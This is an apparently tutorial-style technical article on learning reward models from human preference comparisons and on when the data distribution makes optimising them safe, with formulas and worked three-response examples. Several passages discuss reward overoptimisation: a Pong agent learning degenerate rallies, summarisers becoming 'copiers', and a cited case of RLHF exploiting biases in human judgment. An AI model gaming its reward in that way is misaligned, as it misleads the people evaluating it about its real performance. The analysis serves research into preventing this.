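# Safe and Unsafe Data Distributions for Learning Rewards from Human Preferences

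## How a reward is learned from comparisons and then optimised

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a computer system towards a goal that nobody can write down as a formula. People look at pairs of the system's outputs and mark the one they prefer. A learning algorithm fits a reward model, a function that scores behaviour or responses, to those judgments. A second algorithm then adjusts the system until its outputs score highly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled the idea up to deep neural networks and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied it to text. Most people who have heard of RLHF know it through ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as now one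 part of "post-training", the series of stages that turns a raw language model into a usable one.

The second algorithm's only information about what people want is the reward model's scores. A reward model can closely match people's judgments on the outputs they compared but score other outputs inaccurately, and the optimised system may produce those other outputs. How likely this is depends largely on the data distribution, which is the distribution that the compared prompts, responses or stretches of behaviour come from.

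### States, actions and regret

The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each step, an agent in some state takes an action, receives a reward that depends on the state and action, and moves to a new state. The probability of moving to each new state depends only on the current state and action. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) uses a version that runs for a fixed number of steps and draws the first state from a distribution $\rho$. Lambert's toy example is a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, the action is to switch the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise.

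A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that gives a probability to each action in each state. Running a policy from start to finish produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions, and the rewards along it add up to the return. (Many textbooks shrink later rewards by a discount factor. Work on language models mostly does not.) Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected return of a policy and $J^*$ for the highest expected return that any policy achieves. The regret of $\pi$ is then

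$$\text{regret}(\pi) = J^* - J(\pi),$$

with both terms computed from the true reward $r^*$, the reward function assumed to generate the human comparisons. Zhu and colleagues use the name "suboptimality" for the same quantity.

For language models, the setting usually reduces to a contextual bandit, which has only one step. The prompt $x$ is the state, the whole response $y$ is the action, and the episode ends there. One could treat each token as a separate action, but the reward model scores only the finished text. The expected return becomes the average of $r^*(x,y)$ over prompts from $\rho$ and responses from $\pi$. This one-step setting fits a single question and answer well, but long conversations, games and robotics require the full multi-step process.

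Suppose there is one prompt with two possible responses, A with true reward 1 and B with true reward 0. A policy that picks each response half the time has an expected return of 0.5. The best policy always picks A and has a return of 1, so the first policy's regret is 0.5.

### From comparisons to a reward model

Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare clips rather than score them because they found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially on the robotics tasks. Their contractors watched two clips of one to two seconds each and took three to five seconds to answer. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 answers were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Ziegler and colleagues had labellers pick the best of four continuations of a text, and collected about 5,000 choices for style tasks and 60,000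 for summarisation.

To get from choices to rewards one needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It sets the probability that a person prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give $\sigma(0) = 50\%$. A difference of 1, as in the small example, gives $1/(1+e^{-1})$, so people would choose A over B about 73% of the time. A difference of 3 gives about 95%. Elo ratings in chess similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to predict how often the stronger one wins. When people compare clips of behaviour instead of responses, the sum of the rewards over each clip replaces $r^*(x,y)$.

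The formula depends only on differences between rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a given prompt changes no comparison, so no amount of comparison data can reveal the absolute level. This is harmless because, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization*, two reward functions that differ by a term that depends only on the prompt produce the same preferences and, once optimised, the same best policy. The size of the differences does matter, because it determines how consistently people choose one response over another.

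Fitting the reward model $\hat r$ is then a matter of maximum likelihood: choose the parameters under which the recorded choices are most probable. In practice this means minimising the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)$$

over the dataset, where $y_w$ is the response the person preferred and $y_l$ the one they passed over. If the model scores the preferred response one point higher, that pair adds about 0.31 to the loss. If it scores it one point lower, the pair adds 1.31. The model itself is usually a language model whose last layer gives way to one that outputs a single number. With enough data, and a family of functions that includes the true reward, the fit recovers the true reward differences, though only among the responses that the data distribution actually supplies.

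Two assumptions hold from here on: a single true reward lies behind all the comparisons, and people report their preferences honestly, with random Bradley-Terry noise. Real feedback can violate both. Even the noise differs somewhat from Bradley-Terry. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because the human error rate does not fall to zero as the right answer becomes more obvious. Disagreement between people is a bigger departure from the assumptions. When choosing among four texts, the researchers in Ziegler's team agreed with one another about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%, and they agreed with their hired labellers 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries. Some of that disagreement is noise, but some arises because annotators differ in expertise, attention and values. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) warn in *Reinforcement Learning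 from Human Feedback* that a fit which ignores those differences can be biased.

It is no safer to assume that people choose honestly, if that means their choices track what they care about. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers judged accuracy quickly by checking whether a summary copied sentences from the article, and their summarisation models became what they call "smart copiers". *The Policy Cliff* (2025) discusses a case in which RLHF led a language model to exploit biases in how people judge answers, so that its perceived performance diverged from its actual performance. This problem is separate from the one that the data distribution creates, and choosing better prompts and responses does not fix it, because the labels themselves misrepresent what people care about.

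### From a reward model to a policy

With $\hat r$ in hand, the obvious next step is to look for the policy with the highest expected score. Few practitioners do quite that. They start from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, typically a language model that has already learned to follow instructions from written examples, and they charge a price for moving away from it. The price uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

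$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from the new policy, of the logarithm of each response's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. It is infinite if the new policy can produce a response that has zero probability under the reference policy. In the two-response example, the divergence is about 0.11 when the policy moves from an even split to 73% on A.

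The KL-penalised objective is the expected score minus the price:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho,\, y \sim \pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

A smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from its starting point to raise its score. According to Ziegler and colleagues, the penalty preserves some variety in the responses and stops the policy from moving too far from the range where the reward model is valid. In their style tasks, it also kept the text coherent and on topic. The usual optimiser, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), samples responses from the current policy, scores them, and shifts the policy towards the higher-scoring ones in steps of limited size.

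The objective has an exact solution, and much of the theory rests on it:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each response keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Suppose the reward model is exactly right about A and B and the reference policy splits evenly. With $\beta = 1$ the best policy picks A 73% of the time, and with $\beta = 0.1$ it picks A more than 99.99% of the time.

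Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, uses this solution to avoid training a separate reward model. Solving the equation for the reward gives $\beta \log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, which uses only the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt. The formula then gives the probability of each human choice in terms of the policy itself, so one can fit the policy to the comparisons by maximum likelihood, without sampling during training. The ratio between the two policies still defines an implicit reward, and that reward still comes from a fixed set of compared responses. Lambert notes that DPO often lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected response, and that some researchers suspect the lost probability goes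 to responses that appear nowhere in the data.

### Why the usual guarantee lapses

In ordinary supervised learning, low error on held-out data is good evidence that a model will do well in use, provided the held-out and future examples come from the same distribution. For example, a spam filter that misclassifies 2% of a fresh sample of mail will misclassify about 2% of tomorrow's mail if tomorrow's mail is like the sample.

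Optimising a policy against the model breaks the condition. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, give notation that makes the break easy to see. The reward model learns from a distribution $D_{\text{train}}$, made up of the prompts sent to labellers and the responses of earlier policies. The optimised policy produces its own distribution $D_\pi$, made up of the prompts it meets and the responses it gives. Even the prompts can differ between the two. For any fixed policy the KL penalty is the same whether one uses the learned reward or the true one, so it drops out of the comparison, and the gap between the two objectives is exactly

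$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D_\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y) - r^*(x,y)\big].$$

The average is over $D_\pi$, but a held-out set of comparisons, however large, estimates the in-distribution error, which is an average over $D_{\text{train}}$. The difference between these two distributions is the distribution shift.

Distribution shift also occurs in other applications of machine learning, as when a hospital uses a model trained on another hospital's patients. RLHF is unusual because the reward model itself causes the shift. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, point out that a learned reward determines the distribution on which it will later be evaluated, through the exponential factor in the solution above. This factor is largest where the score is highest, so optimisation shifts probability towards high-scoring responses, both those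 that are good and those that the model overrates.

Adding a third response, C, to the small example shows how bad this can get. The reference policy produces C once in a thousand times and otherwise splits evenly between A and B. The reward model scores A and B perfectly but gives C a reward of 10, when its true reward is 0. Averaged over the reference policy's responses, the absolute error is only 0.01. Optimising with $\beta = 1$ multiplies C's probability by $e^{10}$, about 22,000, before rescaling, and the resulting policy picks C 92% of the time. The average true reward falls from 0.50 to 0.06, despite the KL penalty. With $\beta = 5$, the same error does almost no damage because C stays below 1%, but the average true reward rises only to 0.55.

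Christiano and colleagues saw something similar in practice. When they collected comparisons only at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events.

More data of the same kind would help with C, because labellers would eventually see it often enough to correct its score. It may not help if the family of functions cannot represent the true reward exactly, because the fit must then trade errors in one place against errors in another according to $D_{\text{train}}$. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues on this basis that the procedure may miss the best policy even with unlimited comparisons and optimisation. It attributes overoptimisation,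 in which the true reward falls while the learned reward keeps rising, to the same mismatch.

A distribution shift does not always lead to a bad policy. For their style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues trained one reward model only on responses from the original language model and another on responses gathered throughout training. Human judges rated the resulting policies about equally good.

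## What makes a data distribution safe or unsafe

In Ziegler's style tasks, the policy moved away from the data its reward model was trained on and did well, while Christiano's agent did badly in Pong. Nobody has a general explanation for the difference. In their review of the statistics of RLHF, Liu and colleagues call the question of when it is safe to optimise a learned reward one of the field's most important open problems. In their terms, safety depends on the learned reward's error on the responses the optimiser picks, not its average error on the responses people compared.

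Theorems about coverage partly explain what makes a data distribution safe or unsafe. They show that if a reward model has low error on the data, and the data cover certain policies well enough, then the optimised policy has low regret. The definition below follows the form of these theorems. It does not draw on Fluri et al. (ICML 2025), a central paper on this question.

### Five choices behind the word "safe"

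Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove a typical theorem of this kind for the one-step setting. Suppose that the reward model's mean squared error, averaged over the reference policy's responses, is at most $\varepsilon$, and that its scores stay within a fixed range. Suppose also that policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy never give a response more than $C$ times its reference probability. Then the policy that maximises the KL-penalised learned reward falls short of the best possible policy by at most a constant times $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. (They measure the shortfall in the KL-penalised true reward, which differs slightly from plain regret.)

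Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, study multi-step behaviour and use a different optimiser, based on pessimism. It collects every reward model that fits the comparisons nearly as well as the best-fitting one, then chooses the policy with the best worst-case performance across these models. They assume that the true reward belongs to the family of functions they fit. If every model in the collection has a mean squared error of at most $\varepsilon$ on reward differences between pairs of trajectories, the chosen policy falls short of a target policy by at most $C_r\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $C_r$ depends on the data, the target policy and the family of reward functions.

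Both results bound regret by a function of the error on the data. To turn that into a property of the data distribution $D$, fix a task, an error measure, a class $\mathcal{R}$ of admissible reward models, an optimiser that turns reward models into policies, an error tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a regret limit $L$. The distribution is safe if

$$\text{error}_D(\hat r) \le \varepsilon \;\Longrightarrow\; \text{regret}(\pi_{\hat r}) \le L \qquad \text{for every } \hat r \in \mathcal{R},$$

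where $\pi_{\hat r}$ is the policy that the optimiser returns for $\hat r$. It is unsafe if some model in $\mathcal{R}$ has an error of at most $\varepsilon$ and yet leads to regret above $L$. A pessimistic optimiser works from a set of models instead of one, but the condition is otherwise the same.

To call a dataset safe, one therefore has to specify these five choices. Safety also depends on the task, because the error and the regret both depend on the true reward. Nobody knows the true reward in advance, so a guarantee is useful before training only if it holds for every true reward considered possible.

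The definition covers every admissible model, so a single bad one makes a distribution unsafe, even if all the others with the same error lead to excellent policies. "Unsafe" therefore means that low error on the data cannot, by itself, rule out a bad policy. Training selects one of the many models that fit the data, and it may still reliably select a harmless one. Whether it does so must be tested by experiment. Song and colleagues' negative result on DPO is of this kind. It shows that when the reference policy misses a response, some policy fits the data well and performs arbitrarily badly, but it does not establish how often DPO would find such a policy.

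A safe distribution protects against any admissible model that training might select, so one can rely on it without understanding the training procedure. It gives no protection if training fails to reach an error of $\varepsilon$. That condition is hard to check because, as Tang and colleagues note, preference labels do not directly reveal the mean squared error against the true reward.

### From error on the data to error under the policy

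The link between the two averages is a short piece of algebra called a change of measure. Write $e = \hat r - r^*$ for the reward model's error on a prompt and response. As before, $D_\pi$ is the policy's own distribution of both. Multiplying and dividing by $D$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{D_\pi}[e^2] = \sum_{x,y} D(x,y)\,\frac{D_\pi(x,y)}{D(x,y)}\, e(x,y)^2 \;\le\; C\;\mathbb{E}_{D}[e^2], \qquad C = \max_{x,y} \frac{D_\pi(x,y)}{D(x,y)}.$$

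The fraction is the density ratio, which is 5 for a response that the policy produces five times as often as it appears in the data. Replacing each ratio with the largest one can only increase the sum, which gives the inequality. The absolute value of the average error is at most the square root of the average squared error, so the reward model's estimate of the policy's expected reward is off by at most $\sqrt{C\,\mathbb{E}_D[e^2]}$.

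That bounds the error in one policy's expected reward. Regret compares two policies: the best one, $\pi^*$, and the one that the optimiser returns, $\hat\pi$. If $\hat\pi$ simply maximises the learned reward, the regret splits into three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r^* - \hat r] \;+\; \big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\hat r] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\hat r]\big) \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\hat r - r^*].$$

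The middle part is never positive, because no policy scores higher than $\hat\pi$ on the learned reward. The regret is therefore at most the amount by which the model underestimates the best policy plus the amount by which it overestimates the chosen one. If the density ratio is at most $C$ for both policies and the mean squared error on the data is at most $\varepsilon$, the regret is at most $2\sqrt{C\varepsilon}$. Song and colleagues use the same split with the KL penalty included. Their bound grows with $C$ rather than $\sqrt{C}$ because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. The relevant error is therefore measured on pairs of responses, and a pair's density ratio can be as large as $C^2$.

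This is hard to apply directly because the policy $\hat\pi$ depends on the reward model, so its density ratio is unknown before training. The usual solution is to assume a bound on the ratio for every policy that the optimiser might return. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) describes such a uniform bound as standard, and justifies it by arguing that RLHF refines an already strong reference policy, so only policies near it need to be considered. That argument assumes the data come from the reference policy or something close to it, which may not be the case. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) distinguishes the reference policy from the policy that generated the data, and measures coverage against the latter. If the labelled responses came from a very different system, a penalty that keeps the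 policy near the reference does little to limit the density ratio.

If the policy produces a response that has zero probability under $D$, the ratio is infinite and the inequality gives no useful bound. Language models technically avoid this because they give every possible text some positive probability, as *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes. But a finite ratio can still be extremely large. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) similarly notes that a reference policy with full support does not ensure good statistical coverage.

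Taking the largest ratio is also rather crude, because a single response determines it even if the policy rarely produces that response. Tang and colleagues instead multiply the root error by $\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_D[(D_\pi/D)^2]}$, which averages over responses and is never larger than $\sqrt{C}$. The two factors are equal in the worst case, when a policy puts all its probability on the response with the largest ratio.

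### Three responses, worked through

Take one prompt with three possible responses. The reward model is exact on the first two and badly overrates the third.

| Response | Probability in the data | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Fair | 0.4999 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bad | 0.0001 | 0 | 1.1 |

The mean squared error is $0.0001 \times 1.1^2 = 0.000121$, and its root is 0.011. On new pairs of different responses from the same distribution, the model ranks the better one higher 99.96% of the time. But a greedy policy, which always picks the highest-scoring response, picks the bad response every time. Its true reward is 0 and its regret is 1, the largest possible.

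The greedy policy gives the bad response probability 1, while the data give it 0.0001, so the density ratio is 10,000. The inequality therefore allows a mean squared error of up to $10{,}000 \times 0.000121 = 1.21$ under the policy, or a root error of 1.1. The policy's actual error equals this bound, so no proof could tighten the bound here. In the three-part split of the regret, the model underrates the best policy by 0 and overrates the chosen one by 1.1. The middle part is $1 - 1.1 = -0.1$, so the three parts sum to the regret of 1.

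Song and colleagues use the same type of construction with an arbitrarily large number $n$. The model overrates a response of probability $1/n^4$ by $n$, so the mean squared error on the data is $1/n^2$. As $n$ grows, this error goes to zero, while the error that matters, on the rare response, grows without limit. At $n = 10$ the mean squared error is 0.01, and at $n = 100$ it is only 0.0001, although the model overrates the rare response by 100.

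The distribution in the table is therefore unsafe for any regret limit below 1 when the optimiser is greedy, the reward models are unrestricted and the tolerance is 0.000121. Changing these choices one at a time shows how much the result depends on each.

A stricter error measure that applied the tolerance to the error at every response would exclude the faulty model. Greedy regret could then never exceed $2\varepsilon$, and every data distribution would be safe at that limit. But Song and colleagues call accuracy at every point unrealistic and regard a bound on the average error over the data as the best one can hope for from supervised learning.

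Limiting the admissible models is more practical, though some limits do not help. Zhan and colleagues require rewards to lie in a fixed range. If that range is 0 to 1, the score of 1.1 is inadmissible, but a model that gives the good response 0.999 and the bad one 1 has an even lower error and leads to the same regret. Limiting the structure of the models helps more. Suppose that in every admissible model the fair response's score lies midway between the other two, as it would if reward were a linear function of some measurable quality. A model that ranks the bad response above the good one must then also rank the fair response above the good one, and the data contain many fair and good responses. Any such model has a mean squared error of at least about 0.06, some 500 times the tolerance. The distribution is therefore safe with a regret limit of 0, although its density ratios have not changed.

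Song and colleagues tested such structure in a simulation. They gave each of 100 responses 16 numerical features, made reward a linear function of those features, and drew comparisons only from the first 50 responses. A reinforcement learning method and DPO both raised the probability of the best response, even though it never appeared in the data. In a second simulation, with 500 responses and no shared features, DPO still moved probability towards unseen responses, but the data contained no information about their quality. Zhan and colleagues' coefficient $C_r$ also depends on this structure, because it takes the worst case over the admissible reward functions. If every function is admissible, $C_r$ can be as large as the square root of the largest density ratio, but for restricted families it is often much smaller.

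Changing the optimiser can also change whether a data distribution is safe. Suppose the reference policy matches the data distribution and the optimiser subtracts a KL penalty with weight $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the faulty model in the table leads to a regret of only 0.004, and no model within the tolerance leads to a regret above 0.005. With $\beta = 0.01$, the policy optimised against the same faulty model produces the bad response 82% of the time. A pessimistic optimiser that must choose a single response also avoids the bad one. It picks the good response, because the lowest possible score among models within the same tolerance of the faulty one is about 0.98 for the good response, 0.48 for the fair one and 0 for the bad one.

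For the greedy optimiser, the tolerance has a sharp threshold at a mean squared error of 0.00009998, the smallest error that can make the bad response win. Below that threshold greedy regret is zero, but just above it the regret can be 1. Cutting the error from 0.01 to 0.001 therefore adds no protection against the worst case, even though the error is ten times smaller. The regret limit matters least of the five choices in this example, because greedy regret can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. In a realistic task, it determines how much loss counts as safe.

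### Shift in prompts and shift in responses

The example has only one prompt, so all of its distribution shift lies in the responses. In general, the labelled data have one distribution of prompts, $\rho_{\text{label}}$, and the users of the finished system have another, $\rho$. Write $\mu$ for the policy that produced the labelled responses. The density ratio is then a product:

$$\frac{D_\pi(x,y)}{D(x,y)} = \frac{\rho(x)}{\rho_{\text{label}}(x)} \cdot \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}.$$

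Tang and colleagues factor their averaged coefficient in the same way, into one number for prompts and another for policies. If 10% of the labelled prompts concern medicine but 50% of users' prompts do, the prompt factor is about 1.67. With a policy factor of 3, the root error can then grow by a factor of up to 5. A stronger KL penalty would reduce the policy factor but not the prompt factor, because the penalty acts on responses and doesn't affect what people ask. Reducing the prompt factor requires labelling a different selection of prompts. Even a perfectly representative set of prompts, however, doesn't protect against a policy that answers them in unusual ways.

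Prompt shift exists before optimisation starts, and one can often measure it by comparing logs of real use with the labelled set. Optimisation causes response shift by moving the policy toward styles, lengths, formats or loopholes that were rare in the data (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). The three-response example is an extreme case of response shift.

Researchers have tested prompt shift and response shift separately. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) varied the prompts, the responses or both, in one case by changing the language. To test prompt shift, *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) took reward models trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of news articles, with the same labellers judging both. To test response shift, it kept the prompts the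 same and generated new responses with two versions of a Llama 3 model, one of which had further preference training. DPO's implicit reward did worse than a separately trained reward model under both kinds of shift.

That ordering does not hold everywhere. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) separates token-level shifts, which alter the wording, from shifts to another domain. In its RewardMATH experiments, an explicit reward model's accuracy fell from 98% in distribution to 92% under token-level shift and 56% under domain shift. An implicit model's accuracy fell from 97% to 52% under both shifts, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Across the paper's other experiments, implicit models were again worse under token-level shift but did as well as explicit ones, or better, under domain shift. In-distribution accuracy, which was nearly the same for both RewardMATH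 models, would not have predicted which one would be more accurate after a change of wording. However, these experiments measure accuracy, and how much regret a loss of accuracy causes depends on whether optimisation leads to responses that the reward model misjudges.

Multi-step tasks allow more kinds of change. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes changes in the starting state, in how the world responds to actions, in what the agent observes and in the reward itself. A prompt is a starting state, so prompt shift belongs to the first type. A change in the true reward violates an assumption of the change-of-measure inequality, which covers only covariate shift, where the frequencies of inputs change but the right answer for each input stays the same. If people's preferences change after the labelling, no density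 ratio captures the resulting error.

### Errors that more data removes and errors that it does not

More comparisons would fix the faulty model in the table if the cause is estimation error. In that case, the family of reward functions contains the true reward, but the sample was too small to identify it. A dataset of 5,000 pairs from this distribution contains the bad response about once, so the model's score for that response is close to a guess. A few million pairs would contain it hundreds of times.

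The price of that correction depends on the density ratio. Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, study ordinary regression, where each example has a numerical label. They bound the squared error on a new distribution, up to a constant, by

$$C\,m^2 \;+\; C\,\frac{\log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{n}.$$

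Here $n$ is the number of examples, $|\mathcal{F}|$ is the number of functions in the family, $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails, and $m$ is the largest error, at any input, of the function in the family that comes closest to the truth. The second term is estimation error. It shrinks as $n$ grows, but the effective sample size is only $n/C$. When the ratio $C$ is 10,000, a million examples give an effective sample size of 100.

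The first term does not contain $n$. It comes from misspecification, meaning that no function in the family is exactly right. When the family contains the true function, $m$ is zero and the term vanishes. *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) explains that fitting the training data is then enough in the limit, even under covariate shift, because the same function is best on both distributions. When the family is misspecified, the function that is best on the training data may do poorly on the new distribution.

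Amortila and colleagues prove that this can happen with a family of only two functions. With $C = 100$, let one function be wrong by 0.05 everywhere. Let the other be perfect except in a region that holds 1% of the training data, where it is wrong by 0.5. Both have a mean squared error of 0.0025 on the training data, and a tiny adjustment makes the second fit slightly better. Least squares then picks the second function no matter how large the sample is. If the new distribution lies entirely in the bad region, the second function's mean squared error there is 0.25, which is 100 times the first function's.

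More data from the same distribution lowers the error that training can reach, but misspecification limits how low it can go. The greedy optimiser in the three-response example requires an error below about 0.0001. If the best function in the family has an error of 0.0002, more comparisons from that distribution will not satisfy the condition. Satisfying it requires changing the family, the optimiser or the distribution.

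Misspecification is normal in RLHF, since a neural network is unlikely to represent human judgment exactly. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling* argues that, for this reason, even unlimited comparisons may not lead to the best policy. It proposes reweighting the old comparisons by their density ratios, so that the fit counts most on responses the current policy is likely to produce.

Amortila and colleagues show that some of this error can be avoided without knowing the new distribution. Their alternative to least squares, disagreement-based regression, compares two candidate functions only on inputs where their predictions differ by more than a threshold. In the two-function example, this prevents the second function's many small advantages elsewhere from offsetting its large errors. As the sample grows, the error on any new distribution with bounded density ratios falls to the order of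 $m^2$, with no factor of $C$. The method requires that some function in the family be close to the truth at every input. If the best function is close only on average over the training data, no method that returns a member of the family can avoid the amplification.

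## Measuring how well a reward function fits preference data

The coverage theorems assume a small squared error against the true reward, but developers can't observe this error. They can observe the log loss that training minimises and the share of held-out comparisons that the reward model predicts correctly. Applying the definition of safety to a real reward model requires knowing what each measure leaves out, and when a good score on one guarantees a good score on another.

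Take a prompt $x$ and two responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$, from the data distribution. Write

$$\Delta^* = r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2), \qquad \hat\Delta = \hat r(x,y_1) - \hat r(x,y_2)$$

for the true and learned reward differences. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people choose $y_1$ with probability $p^* = \sigma(\Delta^*)$, and the reward model predicts $\hat p = \sigma(\hat\Delta)$.

### Log loss, choice probabilities and accuracy

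Log loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the choice a person made. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes minimising it as logistic regression on reward differences.

Even the true reward has a positive log loss, because people are inconsistent. On pairs with a true reward difference of 1, its log loss is 0.58, while a model that always predicts 50% gets 0.69. On pairs with a true difference of 3, the true reward gets 0.19. A log loss of 0.6 is therefore close to the best possible on the harder pairs but poor on the easier ones. A more informative measure is the excess log loss, which is the model's log loss minus that of the true reward. It equals the KL divergence between the true and predicted choice probabilities, averaged over pairs.

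Choice-probability distance is the average of $|\hat p - p^*|$. Errors in large reward differences barely change it, because the sigmoid flattens out. A difference of 5 gives a choice probability of 99.3% and a difference of 10 gives 99.995%, so a model that predicts 10 when the true difference is 5 is off by only 0.7 percentage points.

One can estimate $p^*$ by asking several people about the same pair. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) compares predicted probabilities with the observed fractions using the Brier score, the mean squared gap between them. Calibration is a weaker requirement than matching the fractions for each pair. It means, for example, that among all the pairs where the model predicts 80%, people choose the favoured response 80% of the time. A model that has learned nothing and predicts 50% for every pair is calibrated if the order of the responses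 is random. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) measured the calibration of Bradley-Terry reward models on RewardBench2, a benchmark that covers areas such as factuality, mathematics and safety. The paper excluded two models trained by quantile regression because their scores do not translate into choice probabilities.

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that the model puts in the right order. Its value depends on whether the true reward or the recorded choices define the right order. If every pair had a true reward difference of 1, ranking by the true reward would match only 73% of the recorded choices. Accuracy also ignores the size of a mistake. Reversing two responses with rewards of 1 and 0.99 lowers accuracy as much as reversing two with rewards of 1 and −100.

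### Errors in rewards and errors in reward differences

The squared error of reward differences is the average of $(\hat\Delta - \Delta^*)^2$, and the squared error of rewards is the average of $(\hat r - r^*)^2$. They differ because comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt, which Song and colleagues write as $c(x)$. If the two responses in each pair are independent draws from the same distribution, the relation is exact:

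$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat\Delta - \Delta^*)^2\big] = 2\,\min_{c}\, \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat r(x,y) - r^*(x,y) - c(x))^2\big].$$

Half the squared error of differences is thus the squared error of rewards after the best possible correction to each prompt's level.

The constant shifts the scores of all responses to a prompt equally, so it doesn't affect which one is chosen, but it does affect comparisons across prompts. For example, if a reward model adds 3 to the score of every answer to a medical question, a chatbot's average score will rise when its users ask a larger share of medical questions, even if its answers don't improve.

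The constant also complicates pessimism, which takes the worst case over all reward models that fit the data. Zhan and colleagues subtract the expected reward of a reference distribution before taking the worst case, because comparisons limit the uncertainty about differences but not about any single trajectory's reward. Zhu and colleagues give an example with a linear reward and two actions, whose features are $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$. Every comparison depends only on the difference, $(0,1)$, so the data contain no information about the weight on the first feature. The uncertainty in their bound is therefore unlimited unless the second action's features are subtracted from both actions.

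### Four reward models for the same three responses

In the three-response example, the good, fair and bad responses have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the bad one makes up 0.01% of the data. The table compares four reward models on this example. One is exact, one adds 10 to every reward, one multiplies every reward by 10, and the faulty one gives the bad response a reward of 1.1. The first four measures are averages over pairs of different responses.

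| Measure | Exact | Plus 10 | Times 10 | Faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.66283 | 0.66283 | 1.89458 | 0.66289 |
| Choice-probability distance | 0 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.0001 |
| Accuracy against the true reward | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.96% |
| Squared error of differences | 0 | 0 | 20.3 | 0.0005 |
| Squared error of rewards | 0 | 100 | 50.6 | 0.0001 |
| Regret of the greedy policy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

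The faulty model is the only one that produces a bad greedy policy, yet its log loss is almost the same as the exact model's. Only accuracy ranks it last, and a gap of 0.04 percentage points would be very hard to detect. Both the exact and the faulty model would be about 62% accurate on recorded human choices.

Multiplying the rewards by 10 doesn't change the order of the responses, so the accuracy and the best response stay the same. But the log loss rises above 0.69, the value for pure guessing, because the model now assigns 99.3% probability to choices that people make 62% of the time. If people were perfectly consistent, every increase in scale would instead lower the log loss, so no finite reward function would fit best.

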